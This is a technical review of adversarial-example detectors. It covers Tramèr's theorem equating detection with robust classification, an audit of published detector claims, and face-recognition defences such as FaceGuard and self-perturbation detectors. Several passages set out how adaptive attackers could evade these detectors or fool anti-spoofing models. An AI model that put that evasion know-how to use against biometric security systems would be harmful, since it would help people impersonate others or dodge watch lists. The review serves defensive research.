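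Tramèr illustrates this with two hypothetical defences for CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier that labels 90% of images correctly when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4/255. Defence B can also reject images, and it handles 90% of images correctly at 8/255. In 2021 the best classifier trained without extra data managed about 79% at 4/255, so specialists would have doubted the claim for A immediately, but they had no comparable benchmark for B. The theorem shows that the two claims are equivalent, apart from computing time.

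### What the theorem says

Treat the classifier and its detector as a single system f, which either labels an image or rejects it. Let x be a natural image with correct label y. The system is robust on x at distance ε if

f(x) = y, and f(x′) is either y or "reject" for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything. A classifier without a reject option must meet a stricter standard, because it has to give the label y to every image within the distance. The distance d can be any metric, including L∞, L2 and L0. The proof relies on the triangle inequality, which means that going from one image to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly.

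Suppose f is robust at distance ε on some share of natural images. Tramèr's theorem says that the following classifier g, which never rejects, is robust at distance ε/2 on at least the same share:

1. Run f on the submitted image x̂. If f gives a label, output it.
2. If f rejects x̂, search for any image within ε/2 of x̂ that f accepts, and output f's label for that image.
3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

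### The proof

An attacker starts with a natural image x on which f is robust at distance ε, changes it by at most ε/2, and submits the result, x̂.

If f accepts x̂, its label must be y, because x̂ is within ε of x and f gives every such image either y or a rejection.

If f rejects x̂, the search always has something to find, since x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and f accepts x. The search may come across some other accepted image x′ first. By the triangle inequality,

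d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So x′ is also within ε of x, and because f accepts it, f must label it y. In both cases g outputs y, so g can fail only on images where f is not robust. On unperturbed images g copies every label that f gives, so it is at least as accurate as f.

For example, suppose an image is a single number. The clean image is at 0 and shows a cat, and ε is 2. The system f accepts numbers from −0.3 to 0.3 and everything from 1.6 upwards, and rejects the rest. It labels accepted numbers "cat" up to 2 and "dog" beyond that. If the attacker submits 1, f rejects it, and g searches between 0 and 2. The accepted points in that range, from 0 to 0.3 and from 1.6 to 2, are all labeled "cat". If the attacker could submit 1.5, g would search between 0.5 and 2.5 and might find 2.3, which f labels "dog". This is why the guarantee stops at ε/2.

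Engineers use the same idea to correct errors in transmitted data. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn 000 into 111. But it can correct only one, by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is closer to the string it received. If the sender transmits 000, one flip might produce 001, which is still closer to 000, but two might produce 011, which the receiver would wrongly correct to 111.

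Tramèr also proved the reverse. Given a classifier robust at ε/2, one can build a detector that rejects any image within ε/2 of another image that the classifier labels differently. If an attacker moves x by up to ε and the detector accepts the result with a wrong label, then every image within ε/2 of the attacker's image has that wrong label, including the one halfway back to x. But the halfway image is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier was not robust on x. The paper states this result for any metric, but the argument needs a halfway point, which exists for L2 and L∞ but not for every metric. The option to reject can therefore double the perturbation budget a system withstands, but can't increase it further. The detector also rejects natural images that lie close to another label, so its accuracy on unperturbed images falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

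### Auditing published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims of 14 published detectors. Few of the papers reported robustness in the form the theorem requires, so Tramèr estimated it from three error rates:

robust accuracy with rejection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's ordinary error).

One detector, by Raghuram and colleagues, missed at most 19% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 4, at a false positive rate of 20%. The classifier behind it was wrong on 5% of natural images. The theorem therefore implies a classifier that is right on at least 1 − (0.19 + 0.20 + 0.05) = 56% of images under attacks with half that budget. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

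The published figures for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the best one available. The table shows ten of the 14, including the two exceptions, Roth's and Jha's.

| Detector | Dataset and budget ε | Claimed accuracy with rejection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
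| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Xu and colleagues (feature squeezing) | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, L∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
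| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet, L∞ 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

Raghuram's claim for MNIST was even less plausible. The L2 budget was 8.9, which is more than the average distance from one MNIST digit to the nearest digit of a different class. An attacker with that budget can often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which no detector could be expected to flag.

Some of the 12 cases are less damning than others. Yu and colleagues claimed 7% for their detector, only slightly more than the 5% that the best classifier achieved. Tramèr also seems to have measured a single ready-made classifier at every L2 budget on CIFAR-10, and one trained specially for large budgets might have done better than 10%. Most of the detectors had been tested only against attackers unaware of them, but Tramèr treated those results as claims about the worst possible attack. The measurements may have been accurate for the attacks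 used, but the audit shows that nobody should read them as worst-case figures.

A flawed detector can also pass the check. Roth's passed, although Tramèr and colleagues had already criticised it for assuming that every adversarial image could be detected by the quirks found in images from standard attacks.

Classifiers have improved since 2021, but they still fall short of the accuracy that the boldest claims imply. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models, and the most robust one correctly classifies 75.28% of CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Lee's figures imply 81% at 10/255, and Li's imply 80% at 13/255. Accuracy can only fall as the budget grows, so a classifier that reached either figure would still be a breakthrough.

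The formula also applies to newer detectors, such as the one in *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025), which looks for sudden jumps in how an image's representation changes from one layer of the classifier to the next. The classifier correctly labels 92.49% of natural CIFAR-10 images. With 5% false positives, the detector catches 88.86% of images from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at 8/255. The formula gives 1 − (0.05 + 0.1114 + 0.0751), or about 76%, so the theorem implies a classifier with 76% accuracy at 4/255. That is below the 79% of 2021, so the claim passes, but only for attacks that did not target the detector.

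The results for the verifier that Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested against adaptive attacks imply a much weaker claim. With 5.6% false positives, 57.2% of successful attacks missed and a 7.0% ordinary error rate, the formula gives about 30% at 8/255. That figure is unsurprising, which makes it more believable.

Tramèr also compared two certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically guaranteed. A certified classifier reached 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. At 8/255 and 16/255 respectively, they reached 33% and 32%. These results fit the theorem closely, but Tramèr considers the comparison less meaningful here because, with unlimited computing, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every image within the budget.

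### The cost of the search

The classifier g is like an ideal purifier, since it replaces a rejected image with a nearby one that the detector accepts and uses that image's label. Finding the nearby image is hard because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and trying just two settings for each would take 2³⁰⁷² runs of the detector. Gradient-based search is faster but can fail to find an accepted image even when one exists.

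The theorem holds however long the search takes, but the audit also assumes that unlimited computing power would not make robust classification easy. If it did, a detector that implied a slow robust classifier would be unremarkable. Tramèr doubts that it would, for two reasons. Schmidt and colleagues had proved that, for one artificial task, a more robust classifier needs more training data regardless of computing power. Adversarial training also already achieves 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so its lower robust accuracy on new images seems to come from a lack of data.

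Later evidence is mixed:

- *More data and larger models.* *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes work in which robustness on CIFAR-10 rose with both the size of the model and the amount of data, then levelled off near 90%. Part of the remaining error came from altered images that fool people as well.
- *More computing per answer.* Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that OpenAI's reasoning models usually resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that this helps mainly models that are already robust.
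- *A proof for special tasks.* Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, constructed tasks with many valid answers on which a defence that computes after seeing the input provably beats every fixed model of comparable training cost. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions.

Image defences that process each input as it arrives are the closest real counterpart to g. Gluch and colleagues cite tests by Croce and colleagues in which none of these defences improved on fixed defences, though all needed more computation to run. Tramèr's assumption therefore still looks reasonable for image classifiers, though it is unproven.

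The reverse construction is easier to make practical. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the classifier's margin, the gap between its highest label score and the next highest. If there is a limit on how fast the scores change as the image changes, an image that has just crossed into a wrong label must have a small margin, so the detector rejects such images. When the maximum rate of change is known, the detector catches every successful attack within the budget, whatever the attacker knows. For ordinary networks, Zhang and colleagues have to estimate the rate, and the guarantee then covers only some images.

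The detector produces many false positives. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, one version flagged 93.6% of natural images. When Zhang and colleagues adversarially trained the classifier first, this fell to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. They suggest sending refused images to human moderators or asking users for a second proof of identity, but either would be burdensome with nearly a third of genuine images refused. The improvement fits the theorem, because the detector got better when the classifier behind it became more robust.

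### When rejection is costly

Tramèr's definition lets a system reject any perturbed image without penalty, however small the perturbation. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) shows how misleading this can be. A method called CCAT rejected only 1.82% of natural MNIST digits, and its robust accuracy with rejection was 75.5% for perturbations of up to 0.4. But for 99.3% of the digits, a perturbation of 0.02 or less was enough to make it reject the image. An attacker who only wanted images rejected could have succeeded with almost invisible changes.

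Chen and colleagues therefore count a rejection as an error when the perturbation is smaller than some fraction α of the budget. For two labels, they prove that one can build such a system from a classifier without rejection. With the best choice of how much to reject, their bound requires that classifier to be robust at distance

(1 + α)ε / 2.

If rejections don't count as errors, α is 0 and the distance is ε/2, as in Tramèr's theorem. If every rejection counts as an error, α is 1 and the distance is ε, so rejecting images doesn't help. The second case applies to a camera checking a watch list when nobody stops the people whose images it rejects.

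### Attackers who know less

The theorem covers only detectors that no image within the budget can fool, so it doesn't apply to the many detectors that can be fooled in principle by images a real attacker might never find. Gluch and colleagues mention that Garg and colleagues used digital signatures to build classifiers that resist any attacker with realistic computing power, even though an attacker with unlimited power would always succeed. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) offers a provable guarantee for a classifier that runs on a server, may abstain, and shows users only its output. Roth's detector failed against attackers with perfect knowledge, but *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that nobody had yet tested it against attackers who could only submit queries.

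Keeping the early detectors secret added little protection, because adversarial images built against one copy of a detector usually fooled another.

The theorem also assumes that f stays fixed. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studies systems that can reject images and also learn from the unlabelled images people submit. Its theory suggests that combining the two could triple the budget that learning alone can withstand, although the method may fail to find a suitable model. In the paper's experiments, the combination reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier it cites.

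### Does the argument apply to matching?

Tramèr's theorem is about classifiers. What follows is a deduction from its proof.

With a single reference image r, a matcher behind a detector gives each submitted image one of three answers: match, no match or reject. The correct answer for a natural image is "match" if it shows the same face, object or picture as r, and "no match" otherwise. This filtered matcher is a classifier with two labels and a reject option, so the proof still works. If it withstands all perturbations up to ε, then searching for an accepted image within ε/2 of the submitted one gives a matcher that needs no reject option and withstands perturbations up to ε/2. The theorem allows any number of labels, so it also covers many references, where the labels are the names in the database plus "none of these".

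For some uses of matching, the conclusion is stronger. A locked door stays locked whether an image is rejected or fails to match, so the defender can count every rejection as "no match". If the detector stops all impersonation within ε, the resulting matcher does too, at the full distance and with no search. It also wrongly refuses no more genuine users than before. A designer who claims that a detector stops every impersonation attack up to ε is therefore claiming to have built an ordinary matcher that does so.

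For a watch list, the defender can instead count every rejected image as a possible match and send it to a guard, which gives robustness to evasion at the full ε. The two rules treat rejected images in opposite ways, so a matcher that must withstand both attacks without ever rejecting an image needs the search and is robust only at ε/2.

The proof requires a perturbation budget that obeys the triangle inequality, and some realistic attacks have no such budget. Suppose an attacker may cover any one small square of a photograph. Covering a square in one corner is allowed, and so is covering one in the opposite corner, but covering both is not. Tramèr notes that the theorem does not apply to such patches for this reason. The same problem arises when an attacker wears printed glasses to fool a face matcher.

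Auditing a detector for a matching system also requires a good matcher without a detector as a baseline. All four of Bunzel's comparisons are classification tasks, and matching seems to have no equally mature baseline. One candidate is *RetrievalGuard* (2022), which finds the nearest image in a database using embeddings smoothed with random noise. It guarantees that perturbations below a certain L2 size will not change its retrieval score. A detector's claim at ε could be compared with this guarantee at ε/2. The guarantee is only a lower bound on the system's robustness, so a claim that moderately exceeds it is not necessarily suspicious.

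## Detectors in front of face recognition

A CIFAR-10 classifier sorts images into ten kinds of object, all known before training, whereas a face matcher has no fixed list of people. Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021), in *Biometrics*, describe how such a system stores a representation of someone's face at enrolment and compares a new photograph with what it has stored at recognition. New people enrol all the time, but the network that computes these representations usually stays the same.

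Many of the detectors described so far need a fixed list of labels. Feinman's density score compares an image with the training images that share its label, Roth's detector uses the logits, and Grosse's is an extra label. A designer could treat each enrolled person as a label, but might have only one photograph of each and would have to update the detector whenever somebody joined. The attack also differs, because it moves an embedding towards or away from a reference without having to change any label. Kilany and Mahfouz conclude that the common detectors for adversarial faces had worked only in tests where the set of people was limited and was the same in training and testing.

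Genuine face images also vary a great deal. Jain and colleagues list pose, lighting and expression as sources of error, and report that the accuracy of even the best matchers starts to deteriorate once two photographs of the same person are 10 to 12 years apart. A detector has to let all these genuine images through and still detect adversarial changes of a few brightness levels.

### Reading the matcher's inner layers

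Massoli and colleagues built a detector that follows a face through the matcher layer by layer. Their data covered 500 people. For each person they chose a representative at 16 points inside the network, either the average of that person's features or the real photograph closest to the middle of them. The detector then works like this:

1. Run the submitted face through the matcher and record its features at the 16 points.
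2. At each point, measure the distance to all 500 representatives, which gives 8,000 numbers.
3. Feed the numbers to a small neural network that estimates how likely the face is to be adversarial.

The 8,000 numbers track how an image's position changes from layer to layer. A natural photograph should gradually move towards the right person's representative, while an adversarial one might start in that direction and then turn towards someone else's near the end. One version of the small network processes the 16 sets of distances in order, and it did best on the attacks it was trained to recognise.

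Those attacks targeted a classifier. Massoli and colleagues gave the face network an output for each of the 500 people and generated images that it misidentified. They measured detection by AUC (also called AUROC), on which guessing scores 50%. The best result was 99%, for a targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses the wrong name in advance. Some of the attacks changed pixel values by up to 30% of the full brightness range, which must have made them easier to detect.

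Next came attacks on the embedding. Let φ(x) be the features the matcher computes for x, and let g be a photograph of the person the attacker wants to resemble. The attack looks for an x′ that minimises

‖φ(x′) − φ(g)‖²

while changing no pixel value by more than δ, which was 5, 7 or 10 out of 255. It stops as soon as the nearest of the 500 people is the intended one. The untargeted version stops as soon as the nearest is anybody else. Both succeeded more than 95% of the time.

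Massoli and colleagues did not retrain the detectors for these attacks. The table follows the type that had done best on classifier attacks.

| Attack | AUC, targeted | AUC, untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient sign | 98.6% | 92.9% |
| Iterative gradient sign with momentum | 99.1% | 93.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 90.4% | 59.9% |
| Embedding attack, δ = 10 | 97.8% | 57.3% |

Other versions of the detector reached 98% on targeted embedding attacks and 70% on untargeted ones. The 98% is impressive for an attack missing from the training data, but the 70% is only the best result among several versions, the worst of which scored 47%. A designer who chose a version by its results on classifier attacks would have got the 57% in the table.

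Untargeted attacks are hard to detect partly because they stop as soon as the altered face is closer to a stranger than to its owner, when its path through the network's layers still looks fairly normal. That small change is enough to produce the wrong name in a search for the nearest person in a database, but to defeat verification, the similarity to a single reference has to fall below a threshold. Untargeted embedding attacks raised the share of same-person pairs below Massoli's threshold only from 4.1% to between 10% and 13%. So most of the images that this detector finds hardest to catch would not have stopped a verification system from recognising their owner. A real evader would keep altering the image after the nearest name changed, and nobody has measured how well the detector catches these longer attacks.

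Impersonation worked far better. The targeted attack, with δ = 5, raised the share of pairs of different people who passed as the same person from 4.0% to 92.8%. The detector catches these attacks most reliably, provided the attacker doesn't know about it.

### FaceGuard

Deb and colleagues took a different route with FaceGuard. Their detector does not look inside the matcher, and no published attack goes into its training. Instead, a second network keeps inventing new attacks for it to learn from, and a third learns to repair the damage. Each round of training goes roughly as follows:

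1. A generator takes a real face x and a list z of 128 random numbers, and produces a perturbation G(x, z). Adding this to x gives an adversarial face.
2. The face matcher FaceNet measures how similar the adversarial face is to x, and the generator learns to lower that similarity while keeping the perturbation small.
3. A network called a discriminator judges whether the adversarial face looks real, and the generator learns to fool it.
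4. The detector learns to tell the real faces from the adversarial ones.
5. The purifier predicts the perturbation and subtracts it. It learns to restore the match with x, to change as little as possible, and to produce faces that the detector passes.

Without further encouragement, the generator would probably find one effective perturbation for each face and keep producing it whatever z was. The detector would then learn to recognise that perturbation and little else. The diversity loss prevents this by rewarding the generator for a high value of

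‖G(x, z₁) − G(x, z₂)‖₁ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the sizes of all the differences. If two random lists differ by 100 in total and the perturbations they lead to differ by 500, the value is 5. If the generator ignores z, it is 0. (One formula in the paper has a sign that would punish variety, but the step-by-step algorithm in its appendix has the sign right.)

Deb and colleagues tested what each part contributes. For detectors trained in three ways, the table gives the accuracy on AdvFaces, the strongest of the six test attacks, and the average accuracy over all six.

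| What the detector trained on | AdvFaces | Mean of six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The six test attacks themselves | 91.72% | 97.12% |
| Generator without the diversity loss | 95.42% | 98.23% |
| Generator with the diversity loss | 99.84% | 99.81% |

Generated attacks prepare a detector better than real ones, probably because the generator changes throughout training and so exposes the detector to a much wider range of perturbations than any fixed collection contains. When Deb and colleagues trained a detector on the output of a generator that had already finished training, accuracy on AdvFaces was 52.01%, barely better than guessing.

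### What FaceGuard catches and what it repairs

The main test used 9,164 photographs of 1,680 people from LFW, a standard collection of faces. FaceNet had guided the defence's training, but the attacks in the test targeted ArcFace, and neither they nor ArcFace had been used in training. Three of the attacks were well known: fast gradient sign, projected gradient descent and DeepFool. Of the other three, AdvFaces uses a trained network to alter mainly the eyes, nose and mouth, GFLM warps the geometry of the face, and SemanticAdv edits facial attributes.

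FaceGuard's mean accuracy was 99.81%. It flagged 28 of the 9,164 real faces, a false positive rate of 0.31%, and missed 46 of the 54,984 adversarial ones. GFLM accounted for 44 of the misses and AdvFaces for the other two. The wrongly flagged real faces tended to be in extreme poses, and hats and other coverings helped adversarial faces evade detection. On two other face datasets, Celeb-A and FFHQ, mean accuracy was 98.73% and 99.35%.

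AdvFaces was an easier test than the word "unseen" suggests. Deb had also designed that attack, and according to Kilany and Mahfouz, its generator is trained to lower a matcher's similarity score, keep the perturbation small and fool a discriminator. FaceGuard's generator is trained for the same three goals, plus diversity. GFLM and SemanticAdv are better evidence that the detector generalises, since neither resembles anything FaceGuard's generator was built to imitate.

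FaceGuard purifies adversarial images as well as detecting them, because it defends against evasion, where rejecting the image may give the attacker what they want. With no defence, ArcFace accepted 34.27% of same-person pairs in which one photograph was adversarial, at a threshold that accepts 0.1% of pairs showing different people. FaceGuard raised this to 77.46%. Acceptance of unaltered same-person pairs fell from 99.82% to 99.81%, a small change because FaceGuard purifies only the images it flags. The best of five other purifiers reached 61.44% under attack and lowered acceptance of unaltered pairs to 97.54%.

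That still leaves 22.54% of attacked pairs unmatched. The detector missed fewer than one adversarial face in a thousand, so nearly all of these failures must come from faces that FaceGuard flagged and purified but could not restore. A watch list would still need a guard to check those faces and the false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 0.31%, a million ordinary passers-by would produce about 3,100 false alarms, though most of those faces would match normally after purification.

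Deb and colleagues found that small perturbations were harder to detect, but that purifying them did little harm to recognition. Large perturbations were easy to detect but difficult to undo, so an attacker who cares only about avoiding a match could accept detection and make the face as hard to repair as possible.

### Detectors that know only their own attacks

Deb and colleagues also retrained several older detectors on faces, including Massoli's and the ordinary two-class network that Gong and colleagues proposed in 2017. In one experiment, they trained the detectors on three gradient attacks and tested them on all six attacks. Half of the images in each test were natural, so a detector that flagged nothing would score 50%.

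| Detector | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient descent | DeepFool | AdvFaces | GFLM | SemanticAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 94.51% | 92.21% | 94.12% | 68.63% | 50.00% | 50.21% |
| Massoli, unordered layers | 78.35% | 82.52% | 91.21% | 55.57% | 50.00% | 50.00% |
| Massoli, layers in order | 74.61% | 86.43% | 94.73% | 62.43% | 50.00% | 50.00% |

All three detectors were useless against faces warped by GFLM or edited by SemanticAdv. Gong's network failed only because it had not been trained on examples of these attacks. When it was trained on all six attacks, its accuracy on both GFLM and SemanticAdv was 99.92%, higher than on any of the gradient attacks.

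Massoli's detector, by contrast, still did poorly with more examples. Its two versions averaged 69% and 70% after training on all six attacks. Massoli and colleagues had trained and tested on the same 500 people, while Deb and colleagues trained on one collection of faces and tested on another, with no one in both. Deb and colleagues found that the features inside a face matcher mainly represent identity and contain little that separates adversarial faces from real ones. If so, a detector built on those features may partly be learning the people in its training data, and would become less accurate each time new people enrolled. Liu's steganalysis detector, which does not use the matcher, had a different problem. It averaged 74% after training on all six attacks, but only 54% on AdvFaces, its worst result.

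The designers of a competing system ran these retests and used the same fixed threshold for every detector. Better thresholds might have helped some of the detectors, but a second group found the same pattern. In *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations*, Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023) trained a separate network on each of several attacks. The network trained on fast gradient sign images caught 99.9% of images from projected gradient descent but 49.2% from TIM, a gradient attack that produces smoother perturbations. It caught none from AdvMakeup, which uses a generative network to paint adversarial make-up. The network trained on AdvMakeup caught 98.5% of those faces and about a fifth of the images from the other attacks.

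### Training on real faces alone

Wang and colleagues concluded that a detector should not be trained on real attacks. Their method damages half of the real faces in the training set in ways that imitate an attack, then trains a network to separate the damaged faces from the untouched ones. It also needs no matcher, whereas FaceGuard's generator needs one to identify which perturbations work.

The damage comes in three patterns. The first shifts each pixel independently by a random amount of up to 5 brightness levels. The second shifts small blocks of neighbouring pixels together. The third adds small, soft-edged patches of colour where the detail around the eyes, nose and mouth is sharpest, and is meant to resemble the output of generative networks. A detector trained on only one pattern misses some attacks. On high-resolution faces from CelebA-HQ, a detector trained only on the first pattern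 had an AUC of 99.6% for fast gradient sign but 64.5% for TIM, and the second pattern raised the TIM figure to 98.9%. Against AdvMakeup, the first pattern was barely better than guessing, at 50.8%, while the second reached 76.5% and the colour patches 85.5%.

Painted make-up may affect only one eyelid, so the detector divides the face into a 7 × 7 grid, scores each square, and uses the highest score for the whole image. Averaging the scores would dilute the evidence from altered squares. For AMT-GAN, another make-up attack, the AUC was 88.4% using the maximum and 81.9% using the average.

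The complete detector scored between 99.7% and 100% on eight gradient attacks on LFW faces, and between 91.7% and 99.7% on CelebA-HQ. On the two make-up attacks it scored 96.6% and 89.7%. Wang and colleagues also report that a detector trained on LFW failed on adversarial faces made from CelebA-HQ. A company would therefore have to train the detector on photographs much like the ones its users submit, and might have to retrain it after changing its cameras.

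Another problem with the gradient results is that most of the test attacks were too weak to fool ArcFace. They could change each pixel value by at most 5 levels, and an appendix to the paper shows that seven of the eight hardly ever succeeded. The highest success rate was 1.72%. At 10 levels, the strongest attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. The main test therefore measured how well the detector finds perturbations that mostly don't fool ArcFace. This probably did not inflate the detector's results, since larger perturbations are easier to detect. In a side experiment, a network trained on fast gradient sign images with a limit of 5 levels caught all of those with limits of 10 and 15, but only 54.3% at 3 and 9.2% at 2. Still, an attack that reliably fools ArcFace may leave different traces from one that doesn't, and the paper gives no separate result for the images that fooled it.

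Some of the same researchers later replaced the first two hand-made patterns with noise generated from statistics. In *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) estimate the average and variation of about 1,000 fast gradient sign perturbations. For every batch of training images, they shift these statistics at random, draw new noise from the shifted distribution and apply it only to detailed, eye-catching parts of the picture. They argue that the perturbations of different attacks follow similar distributions, so enough random shifts will cover them all. The table compares the AUC of the two detectors on faces.

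| Attack | Self-perturbation | Perturbation Forgery |
|---|---|---|
| TIPIM (gradient attack made for faces) | 92.6% | 98.9% |
| AdvMakeup | 96.6% | 97.6% |
| AMT-GAN | 89.7% | 92.2% |
| Adversarial stickers | 99.8% | 99.99% |
| Adversarial glasses | 92.4% | 99.99% |
| Adversarial masks | 98.6% | 99.99% |

The self-perturbation detector had scored 100% on TIPIM faces from LFW in its own paper. The lower figure here may be due to the smaller budget of 4 levels instead of 5.

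The near-perfect scores on stickers, glasses and masks may not carry over to attackers who physically wear them in front of a camera. The 2023 paper describes these as editing attacks and explains that they are easy to detect because editing leaves obvious traces. A photograph of someone wearing printed glasses has no editing traces.

*Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes a more general detector, trained on fast gradient sign images, that averaged 99.80% accuracy on other gradient attacks. It also did worse on the face attack TIPIM, with a macro-F1 of 84.39%. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to performance on natural and adversarial images.

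### Attackers who know about the detector

Deb and colleagues tested FaceGuard against six attacks, all of which targeted only the matcher and not the detector. The 99.81% figure therefore applies only to a zero-knowledge attacker, as do Massoli's results and those for the self-perturbation detector.

Tramèr's theorem gives a rough idea of what FaceGuard's figures would imply if they held against every attacker. FaceGuard had a false positive rate of 0.31% and missed 0.08% of attacks, and ArcFace wrongly rejected 0.18% of unaltered pairs, so robust accuracy with rejection would be about 99.4%. The theorem would then imply that a face matcher with no detector could recognise its users 99.4% of the time against attacks with half the perturbation budget. In Deb's comparison, a matcher protected by ordinary adversarial training accepted 11.23% of attacked pairs, which is worse than no defence.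 The calculation is loose, because the six attacks share no single budget and the 11.23% applies to full-strength attacks. But the gap is so wide that the detector's success almost certainly depends on the attackers ignoring it.

An adaptive attack on FaceGuard looks straightforward to build. The detector is a small convolutional network with ordinary gradients, so Bryniarski's selective method would apply. The attacker would lower the face's similarity to the reference while the two still match, and lower the detector's score once they don't. The purifier is also a neural network, so an attacker could instead search for a face that still doesn't match the reference after purification.

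An experiment by Deb and colleagues hints at how FaceGuard would fare against an attacker who also tries to fool its detector. FaceGuard's generator normally learns to fool only the discriminator. When they used one network as both discriminator and detector, so the generator also trained against the detector, detection accuracy on AdvFaces fell to exactly 50%. They had expected this, since a generator that keeps learning to fool a detector should eventually leave it unable to tell adversarial faces from unaltered ones. The experiment changed how FaceGuard was trained and did not attack the finished system, but a real attacker would have the same goal as the generator.

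Wang and colleagues tested Perturbation Forgery against an attacker who knew the detector, but only on CIFAR-10. The detector's AUC stayed between 90% and 92%. Their attack maximised the sum of the classifier's loss and the detector's loss with a fixed weight of 1, and such a sum can waste the perturbation budget on a goal the attack has already reached. The main experiments also include three attacks labelled "adaptive", among them AutoAttack, but these attackers could not see the detector. The claim that similar distributions cover all attacks is also weakest against an attacker who knows the detector, because it concerns the noise that existing attacks produce, and Bonnet's steganographic attack showed that an attacker can choose a different kind.

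*Adversarial Defense by Latent Style Transformations* (2020) reports a test on faces in which the attacker targeted both the classifier and the detector. Detection accuracy was over 80%, and the false positive rate was under 20%. Even if a stronger attack did no better, few services could accept flagging close to one in five genuine users.

The most developed joint attack on a face system targets both the recognition model and a different kind of filter, the anti-spoofing model. Many systems include one to check that a live person is in front of the camera, not a printed photograph or a screen. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* that anti-spoofing models also stop a significant share of adversarial faces, although they were not designed to. The attacker in their study alters a spoof image to make the system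 accept it as a live picture of the victim. The attacker has no access to either model, so the attack is developed on substitute models and relies on the altered image also fooling the real ones.

Zhou and colleagues' attack has three parts. The first pushes the image's features away from those typical of spoofs, which transfers better than lowering the substitute model's spoof score. The second accounts for how a photographed print differs in appearance from a live face. Inside the matcher, it rescales the attacker's features to the same mean and spread as those of the victim's photograph before comparing the two. The third addresses conflicts between the matcher's gradient and the anti-spoofing model's. Bryniarski's orthogonal method subtracts the conflicting part of a gradient at each step, whereas Zhou and colleagues penalise the difference between the two gradients at randomly altered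 copies of the image, which steers the search towards regions where they agree. In their tests on two anti-spoofing datasets, with 1,000 pairs of faces from each, the attack outperformed earlier ones.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable attack on FaceGuard, Massoli's detector or the self-perturbation detector. The table of defences in Kilany and Mahfouz's survey lists six detectors but names only standard attacks beside them, none designed to evade a detector. Kilany and Mahfouz do warn that attackers have bypassed many detection schemes, and that modules such as FaceGuard depend on how well their designers model the variety of attacks.

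### Joint detection of physical and digital attacks

A face recognition system may already run one model to catch physical attacks, such as printed photographs and masks, and another to catch deepfakes. An adversarial example detector would be a third. Balykin, Polevoda and colleagues argue in *Paired-Sampling Contrastive Framework for Joint Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (2025) that separate models make a system slower and more complicated, and leave it open to attacks that combine physical and digital methods. Researchers have therefore started to build single detectors for both kinds of attack. Deb, Liu and Jain built one of the first in 2023, which *Unified Face Attack Detection via Fine-Grained Semantic Guidance* (2026) cites.

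Designers have tried several ways to make one model detect such different attacks. *MS-MFAD* (2026) describes a method that generates artificial training images with signs of both physical and digital attacks, so that the network has to learn what the two have in common. This resembles self-perturbation. According to *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection* (2025), other designs build on models trained to match images with text, or learn to reconstruct genuine faces and treat any face they reconstruct poorly as an attack.

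Balykin and colleagues at ID R&D train their network on automatically matched pairs of selfies, one genuine and one an attack. The two pictures are otherwise alike, so that the network has to learn from the signs of the attack. On a public benchmark for joint detection, its error rates on attacks and on genuine faces averaged 2.10%, better than earlier methods. The model needs about 4.5 billion arithmetic operations per image, which is light enough for everyday use. If the two error rates were equal, though, it would wrongly refuse about 21,000 of every million genuine users, nearly seven times as many as FaceGuard flagged in its own, quite different test.

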